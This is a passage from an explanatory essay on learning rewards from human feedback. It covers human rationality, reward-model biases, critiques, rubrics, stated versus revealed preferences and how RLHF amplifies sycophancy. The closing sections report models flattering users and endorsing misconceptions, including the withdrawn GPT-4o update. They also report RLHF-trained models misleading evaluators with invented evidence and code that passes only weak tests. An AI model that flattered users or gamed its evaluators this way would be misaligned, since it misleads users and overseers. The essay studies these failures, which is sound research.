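Hardly anyone would object to developers adopting the common judgement about anchoring, but doing so is harder to justify when the common judgement is bad. Parents and teachers once widely treated left-handedness as a bad habit and made children write with their right hands. A network trained only on their writing could reproduce their opinion perfectly. If developers then adopted that opinion, their system would treat a left-handed child's choice of hand as an error to correct.

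Disagreement between people causes a different difficulty, which more accurate prediction would not resolve. Suppose a network correctly predicts that 55 per cent of people think it is a bias to pay a rude seller less, and 45 per cent think it is reasonable. The developer still has to decide whether to follow the majority, apply each user's own view to that user, or leave the effect of rudeness as it is.

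Pretraining can still save developers a great deal of work. Nobody could write down every circumstance in which people regard a choice as a mistake, but a pretrained network may have learned most of them. Developers would then only need to state whose judgement they are adopting and check that the network has learned it correctly.

### Do language models know how people choose?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, ran such a check on models from 2024. They used choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between gambles. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes the same dataset, gives an example with two gambling machines. Machine A pays $26 95 per cent of the time and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 95 per cent of the time and $23 otherwise. Participants received a tenth of any winnings as a bonus, and nothing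 if they lost. Machine A pays more on average ($24.65, compared with $21.10), but Machine B always pays at least $21.

Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict which gamble people would choose in 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. They compared the predictions with people's choices and with those of a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout, or expected value. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

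| Predictions from | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The strongest models predicted that people would follow the expected-value rule far more closely than people do. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step, the correlation between its predictions and the rule rose from 0.41 to 0.93, but the correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose than when they asked it about people.

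In a second test, the models had to infer preferences from choices. They saw 47 decisions in which someone ended up with a certain sweet, sometimes along with others, and ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked that sweet. Giving up two other sweets for it, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. People's rankings closely match those of a model that assumes others choose almost rationally, so GPT-4o had learned how people interpret one another, including their tendency to overestimate each other's rationality.

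This is good for a developer who wants the network to judge as people do, but less good for one who wants it to recognise errors, because an observer who expects too much rationality will read mistakes as preferences. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match what people expect of others and one to match what people do.

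The word "rational" in their title also contains a normative assumption. They count the option with the higher expected value as the rational choice, but someone who picks Machine B may simply dislike a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing. The models predicted too few choices of this kind, but the data can't settle whether the people who made those choices were mistaken.

### Evidence from newer models

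Nobody seems to have repeated both tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which studies a number-guessing game. In a common version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and players who expect unlimited reasoning from each other all choose 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they expected too much logic from their human opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick among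 the models in the study, so the problem extends beyond the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

Language models can also underestimate people's rationality. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in business experiments. In one experiment, participants forecast a series of figures, and the researchers measured how far each new figure changed the next forecast, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it completely. In a stable environment, the best value was 0 and people averaged 0.59. In an unstable one, the best value was 0.94 and people averaged 0.89. All the models reacted less than people in both environments, which made them more rational than people in the stable environment and less rational in the unstable one.

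Other recent studies look at the choices models make for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 or more with the expected-value rule, compared with 0.14 for people. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen because people tend to depart from the rule on them, so the size of the gap may be untypical. The researchers attribute the models' behaviour to training in mathematical reasoning. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average than the safe option, and 3 per cent of the time when it was worth less.

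The trend differs by task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs.

Similar choices can also come from different processes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as kitchen knives. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat. A psychological theory attributes this effect in people to a shift of attention from price to quality. The researchers tested ten of the models for this shift by varying prices and descriptions, and found it in full in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and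 context. A developer who compared only the choices would have concluded that the models weigh products as people do.

None of these studies of models' own choices shows how well the models predict people. A model that chooses well may still predict people's mistakes, just as a good chess player may know exactly which blunder a beginner will make. *S1CogBench* (2026) compares the two abilities directly and finds that a model can be good at choosing but bad at predicting people. In one of its tasks, a model called Qwen earned more than any other open model but gave the choices that people made a typical probability of about 9 per cent, when guessing would have given 20 per cent. In another task, the model that earned the most also predicted people best. A reward model needs to predict and interpret people, and a high score on problems with correct answers is poor evidence that it can.

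### Predicting choices without explaining them

If a pretrained model's priors about human behaviour are wrong, developers can train it directly on human behaviour. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what a participant will do in a given experiment.

In the theorem's terms, Centaur is an attempt to learn the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already had the whole policy, so a perfect Centaur would only give a developer what their proof takes as given. It would predict that the coffee drinker has four cups tomorrow, and how many he would have if coffee cost twice as much. Its training doesn't require it to represent any of those cups as a mistake, and a version that did would score no better on prediction. Something inside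 the network may correspond to what the man wants, but a researcher would need more than predictive accuracy to identify it.

Centaur also shows how hard it is to learn the policy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur models on a game in which players gather clues before a final choice. The models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models without the extra training, and played very differently from people. Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, predicted people better than six other open models in one of the *S1CogBench* tasks, but it gave the choices people made a typical probability of only about 26 per cent, where guessing among four options gives 25. Training on human choices does not guarantee good predictions in a new setting, and chatbot users ask about new things all the time.

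### Reward models that start from different networks

If pretraining supplied the correct prior, a developer's choice of pretrained network should not matter much. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it does matter. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama networks and others on Google's Gemma. They recorded the score that each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

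Psychologists distinguish words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", from words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The ten top-scoring words for the Gemma group included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a bias toward certain words.

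Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the networks underneath. DPO treats an answer's reward as the amount by which training has made it more probable, and the same idea can describe the difference between two networks even if neither came from the other. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, the researchers score the word as

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p).

The logarithms show which network favours the word, and the average of p and q keeps words that are very unlikely under both networks from dominating the list. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary and "Love" had nearly the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew as the models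 got larger, so the two families did not converge with scale.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma network, using the same human comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing. In runs on a second dataset, more comparisons narrowed the gap further, and roughly 100,000 were needed to remove most of it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000. A pair of reward models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves part of the original network.

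This is strong evidence that the starting network affects the learned reward, since nothing else differed in the controlled runs. It is weaker evidence that either network is wrong, because people disagree about whether love or freedom matters more, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot use. Christian and colleagues also studied values rather than judgements about mistakes. Still, a developer who relies on the pretrained prior is choosing between different priors, perhaps without knowing it.

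Additional comparisons brought the Llama and Gemma reward models closer together because the votes contained some information about the values on which they differed. If two reward models had different priors about whether raters want agreement or are giving in to it, the votes would contain no information about that difference, so there would be no reason to expect more comparisons to bring the models closer.

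## Does feedback in words get around the problem?

Asking raters is the simplest way to find out whether they want agreement or merely give in to it. A rater who preferred the warm but false answer about antibiotics can give a reason, such as the answer's kindness. They can state a standard, such as that medical advice should be accurate even when it is unwelcome. They can also disavow the choice, as a social media user does by saying "I clicked on it, but I do not want more of it". A vote or click contains none of this information, and developers have begun to train on feedback that includes it.

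### Written critiques

A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the human label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with only two options can often guess the right verdict, so this reward reinforces bad critiques too. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks an answer about the French Revolution for its structure and calls both answers factually correct, although the human critic had marked the other answer down for historical errors. About 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

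The researchers, who work at Alibaba, therefore compared each of the model's critiques with a person's critique of the same answers. A second language model picks out the main points of both and measures their overlap as an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the person also made with the share of the person's points that the model covered. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5, and a wrong verdict earns 0. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, so they trained another network to predict the bonus for the rest.

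With the bonus, their smaller model, of 7 billion parameters, agreed with the labels more often on all seven benchmarks, and its average rose from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper gives 64.8 per cent, but that is the average of only the first six benchmarks.) The researchers then used the reward models with and without the bonus to train two chatbots. AI judges preferred the answers of the chatbot trained with critiques 52 per cent of the time and those of the other 39 per cent, and the rest were ties.

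These are real gains, but under the scoring rule a written critique can never override the vote. Suppose a rater votes for the agreeable answer about flu and writes, "Warm and reassuring, but wrong about antibiotics." A reward model that writes exactly this and picks the accurate answer scores 0, while one that picks the agreeable answer scores at least 1, however poor its critique. When Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus to good critiques with verdicts that didn't match the vote, the average fell to 62.8 per cent. But most of the benchmark labels come from human votes, so the drop doesn't show that the votes were right.

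Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, get more detail out of each human critique by turning it into a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. If a model's critique covers m points correctly, omits o and misstates w, its score is

2m ÷ (2m + o + 2w).

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. When all of a model's attempts reach the wrong verdict, the model receives the checklist and its marks, but not the label, and is prompted to revise one attempt. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, using 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 without. They too credit a critique only if its verdict matches the label, and they keep a revision only if it meets the same condition.

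### Rubrics and written principles

Developers can also start from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. A language model acting as judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way outperform strong baselines, including on multiple-choice questions with known answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, says rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. However, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that scoring answers one at a time against a list leaves room for gaming.

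A rubric for the flu question might give points for explaining that flu is viral, for saying that antibiotics do not work on viruses, and for being warm. The blunt answer meets the first two criteria and the agreeable answer meets the third. If all three count equally, the blunt answer wins 2 points to 1. If warmth counts three times as much as each other criterion, the agreeable answer wins 3 to 2. The rubric makes the trade-off explicit, which is an improvement on a vote, but the developer still has to choose the weights.

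Some developers learn the criteria from votes instead. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, rewarding both when the verdict matches an ordinary pairwise label. If raters favour agreement, a criterion such as "affirms the user's view" would help predict their votes, so training would encourage it. A developer could read that criterion and delete it, but would then be making a judgement about what users want that goes against the votes.

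*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, directly tests written principles against plain comparisons. The researchers started with a dataset in which more than 7,000 people had explained in a paragraph what was good or bad about individual answers. A language model turned these paragraphs into yes-or-no judgements, such as "accuracy of information: yes". The researchers kept a judgement only if every annotator of that answer had raised much the same point, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched the extracted judgement 89 per cent of the time.

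The researchers then trained a reward model to output "yes" if an answer satisfies a given principle and "no" otherwise. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so an answer with a 90 per cent chance of "yes" scores ln 9, or about 2.2. They also trained a Bradley–Terry model on preferences between the same answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly on two benchmarks, both mainly about whether answers are right.

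| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry model | Principle chosen for each category | Accuracy as the only principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.9 |
| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The principle-based model did better, but the testers chose a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used accuracy as the principle for every question, its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Much of the original lead therefore came from the testers' choice of principles, information that the Bradley–Terry model never received.

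Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also trained a chatbot with each approach. On Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, it scored 44.0 before training, 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model and 55.6 after training with principles. In this experiment, only the principle-based judge reasoned step by step before scoring, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

For the flu question, a competent judge that applies the principle of accuracy will favour the blunt answer however the raters voted. This avoids the bias because the developers decided that accuracy should determine which answer is better.

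### Speech is behaviour too

A defender of the no-free-lunch theorem can reply that a person's policy covers what they say as well as what they do, so for any reward function, some planner produces all of their votes and all of their statements about those votes. A coffee drinker who says he wants to cut down may mean it, or he may want his four cups and say otherwise to please his doctor. The indifferent planner reproduces both his remark and his coffee drinking.

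In the flu example, the votes gave the agreeable answer, A, a 0.405-point lead, which is the sum of the raters' real preference, Δu, and the bias in their votes, Δb. Suppose the same raters say they prefer the accurate answer, B, as strongly as a 1-point lead would indicate. Their statements may also have a bias, Δc, so Δu + Δc = −1.0. Many combinations of Δu, Δb and Δc fit both figures.

| Account of the raters | Preference for A over B (Δu) | Bias in votes (Δb) | Bias in statements (Δc) |
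|---|---|---|---|
| They want the truth, but agreement sways their votes | −1.0 | 1.405 | 0 |
| They like agreement, but claim to want the truth | 0.405 | 0 | −1.405 |
| They mildly want the truth, and both signals are biased | −0.3 | 0.705 | −0.7 |

A developer can work out from votes and statements together that the two biases differ by 1.405 points, but not how large either bias is, however many of both they collect.

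If the listener assumes that people report their wants accurately, however, Δc is zero and the first row follows. A much weaker assumption also helps. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a rater wants truth or agreement. If 90 per cent of people who want the truth would say so, and only 10 per cent of people who want agreement would claim to want the truth, a rater's claim to want the truth raises the probability that they do from 50 to 90 per cent. Votes alone could not change this probability. But if 80 per cent of people who want agreement would claim to want the truth, because it sounds better, the claim raises the probability only to 53 per cent.

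We can't learn these percentages from what people say, because checking them requires some other way of knowing what people want. The listener has to assume that people are considerably more likely to say they want something when they do want it than when they don't. This is a normative assumption, and a good one for most purposes. Most people rely on it every day. It rules out most of the theorem's strange cases, including the man who asks for coffee because he hates it.

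So the formal reply is weak when someone asks for a shorter answer, since they gain nothing by misreporting what they want. It is stronger when one preference sounds respectable and the other does not. For example, people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy flattery.

### What people say and what they click

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. They have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because what people say may predict their behaviour poorly or reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Social media companies also rely mostly on revealed preferences, ranking posts by clicks, replies and time spent.

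Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far engagement diverges from what users say they want on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set was a baseline that already reflected the user's choice of whom to follow. Participants saw the two sets mixed and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

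The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations, which describe how much tweets normally vary. Compared with the baseline, the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Users rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that this algorithm made people spend more time on the site. An engineer who relied on time spent would conclude that users liked the feed, including the political tweets they said they would rather not see.

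In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from people's answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest. This feed was happier, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, with less anger, sadness and anxiety. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. They became much rarer when the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, a standard the researchers had added.

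The simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the algorithm, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study is still good evidence that stated and revealed preferences differ, but it cannot show which is mistaken. Someone who lingers over an angry tweet and then asks for fewer may see the lingering as a weakness, or may be giving the answer expected of a reasonable person. Many observers consider it a bias to want to hear only from one's own side, but people expressed that wish when the survey gave them a chance to reflect, and Milli and colleagues suggest that it may be partly deliberate.

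Some kinds of behaviour also match people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. For posts they liked or reposted, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, there was almost no correlation (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans).

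The algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more posts to argue with. They have not tested this explanation causally, and their figures for likes, reposts and replies are based on 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, the user could clear up the confusion in a sentence, because almost everyone would agree that "I replied because I disagreed" is a reason to show fewer such posts.

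### Reasons made up afterwards

A sincere speaker can still be wrong about their own reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants did not report the switch in 91 per cent of the 200 cases. One had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the switch, this participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

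The study is small. Some participants wrote justifications that matched their original choice, and 40 per cent showed some awareness of the switches. In ordinary labelling, nobody swaps the answers. But the experiment shows that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made, so a plausible critique is weak evidence of why a rater voted as they did.

Wu also recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist. They were presumably not lying. A rater swayed by confident prose may just as sincerely write that an answer was thorough. To learn from such a critique, a developer has to assume that raters are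 honest and that they know why they chose as they did.

Standards are safer than reasons in this respect, because someone who says "Medical advice should be accurate" can be faithfully reporting what they want even if accuracy didn't influence their last vote. But the standards people state can still change with the order of the questions.

### Goals, beliefs and trade-offs

Feedback in words is especially useful for separating what a rater wants from what they believe. A vote for the false answer about antibiotics combines the two. If the rater explains, "I chose A because I want to be well by Friday," the developer learns the goal and can ask a doctor whether antibiotics would help. They would not, so the vote was a mistake by the rater's own standard. The developer needs to trust the rater about the goal but not about medicine. If the rater writes only that A is accurate, the critique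 repeats the false belief, and a reward model trained to match human critiques learns to repeat it too.

Trade-offs are harder to put into words. Most people who want both accuracy and kindness cannot say how much of one they would give up for the other, but a rubric needs a number for this. The natural way to find it is to show people particular answers and ask which they prefer. Their choices are then votes again, subject to the same influences as before.

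## Which systematic rating errors have shown up in trained models?

Raters' votes reflect everything that influenced them, so a reward model can learn a bias that many raters share and pass it on to a chatbot. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false or unsound. Researchers have measured sycophancy in votes, reward models and finished chatbots, and have described mathematically when training makes it worse.

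### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

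To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 qualities, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a logistic regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of new comparisons correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen. But crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, and no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

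Sharma and colleagues then tested whether true answers are rated above false ones that agree with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated highly persuasive answers that endorsed them. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive falsehoods, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehoods scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's misconception and could not look anything up, so many of them probably chose the falsehood because they believed it, not because it flattered anyone.

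### When training amplifies agreement

Raters' bias toward sycophantic answers does not always make the trained model more sycophantic. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased, but when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers, other forms decreased. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what determines whether sycophancy increases or decreases.

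Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. Let t be 1/β, so that a weaker KL penalty means more optimisation pressure. By the formula behind DPO, each answer's probability in the ideal trained model is its starting probability × e^(t·r) ÷ Z, where Z is the average of e^(t·r) over the starting model's answers. Its rate of agreement is therefore the average of g × e^(t·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting rate, which is the average of g, gives

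change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(t·r)) ÷ Z.

Because Z is always positive, training increases agreement exactly when agreement and e^(t·r) have a positive covariance across the starting model's answers, meaning that they tend to be high together.

Suppose a model agrees with the false claim about flu in 20 per cent of its answers, and that an answer scores 1 if it agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it. At t = 1, the covariance is 0.27 and Z is 1.34, so agreement rises by 0.27/1.34, or about 20 percentage points, to 40 per cent.

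For small t, e^(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r, and the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ t × p × (1 − p) × reward tilt,

where p is the starting rate of agreement. The reward tilt is the amount by which the reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones on average. Light optimisation therefore moves behaviour in the direction of the tilt. The product p × (1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, so such a model has little agreement to amplify.

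Under heavy optimisation, a few answers with exceptional scores can matter more than the average score. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine out of ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher on average, so light optimisation increases agreement. But once the strength of optimisation, t, passes about 0.3, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh this difference and agreement falls below its starting level. A few agreeing answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect. This can matter in practice, because a β of 0.05 corresponds to t = 20.

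Best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, works in a similar way. It changes agreement by N times the covariance between g and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If a model agrees 20 per cent of the time and its agreeing answers always score higher than its other answers, the best of four will agree 59 per cent of the time.

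### How votes produce a tilt

Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to votes on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and developers have unlimited labels, B equals the reward tilt. In the flu example, where 60 per cent of raters chose the agreeable answer, both are 0.405.

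The statistic B averages log-odds rather than counting wins. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing answers beat corrections 70 per cent of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 2 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56 per cent of all comparisons, but B is −0.10, and light optimisation makes the model agree less. A developer who checked only whether raters usually chose agreement would wrongly predict that the model would agree more.

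If the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly, a positive B does not guarantee a positive tilt. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is positive when B is large enough compared with the misfit. For example, if all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and differ by 1 percentage point on average, any B above 0.11 is enough.

B can be positive for users on both sides of a debate, because raters may favour answers that agree with the user. A dataset that represents both sides equally could therefore still teach a model to agree with everyone. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive even when they know the user is wrong, or that they may share the user's misconception. The researchers conjecture that, if shared misconceptions are important, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts.

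### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a quiz question plus either a user's belief ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

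On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than those that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. If the scores had nothing to do with agreement or accuracy, each kind of answer would have scored higher on about half of the prompts, so the reward models did favour accuracy on balance. But in the ideal case, training acts on each prompt separately, so favouring accuracy on one question does not prevent false agreement on another.

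The researchers then sorted the prompts by the direction of their tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a separate model's ordinary answers. As N grew, agreement increased on prompts that tilted towards agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers, but it does show that a tilt measured on instructed answers carries over to answers written without those instructions. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

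The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is a rough guide to what happens in real chatbots. The instructions may have changed the answers' length and tone as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for either, so some of the tilt could reflect a preference for an encouraging style. They also used a few fixed phrases to insert the users' beliefs, and not all of these beliefs are really misconceptions. For example, one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also much smaller than those available to large companies.

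### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April, the company had seen that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

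The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Adding a thumbs signal can turn a reward that favours correction into one that favours agreement, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal has a tilt of −0.3, which favours correction, and the thumbs signal has a tilt of +0.5, which favours agreement. The tilt of the combined reward is the weighted average of the two. With 20 per cent of the weight on thumbs, it is −0.14. With 40 per cent, it is +0.02, and light training starts to increase agreement.

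OpenAI's explanation fits this mechanism, but it is only an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Its account of the testing is stronger evidence because it describes the company's own decisions. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

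### Answers that convince without being correct

Raters can also reward an answer because they cannot see its flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training exploits this, using two models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while DeepSeek Coder wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was right and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

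Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgements of arguments, and the other from votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available.

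| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | Wrong answers that people accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases people approved of the trained model's work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, people ended up wrong on 58.5 per cent of the reading questions, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

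The trained reading model supported wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

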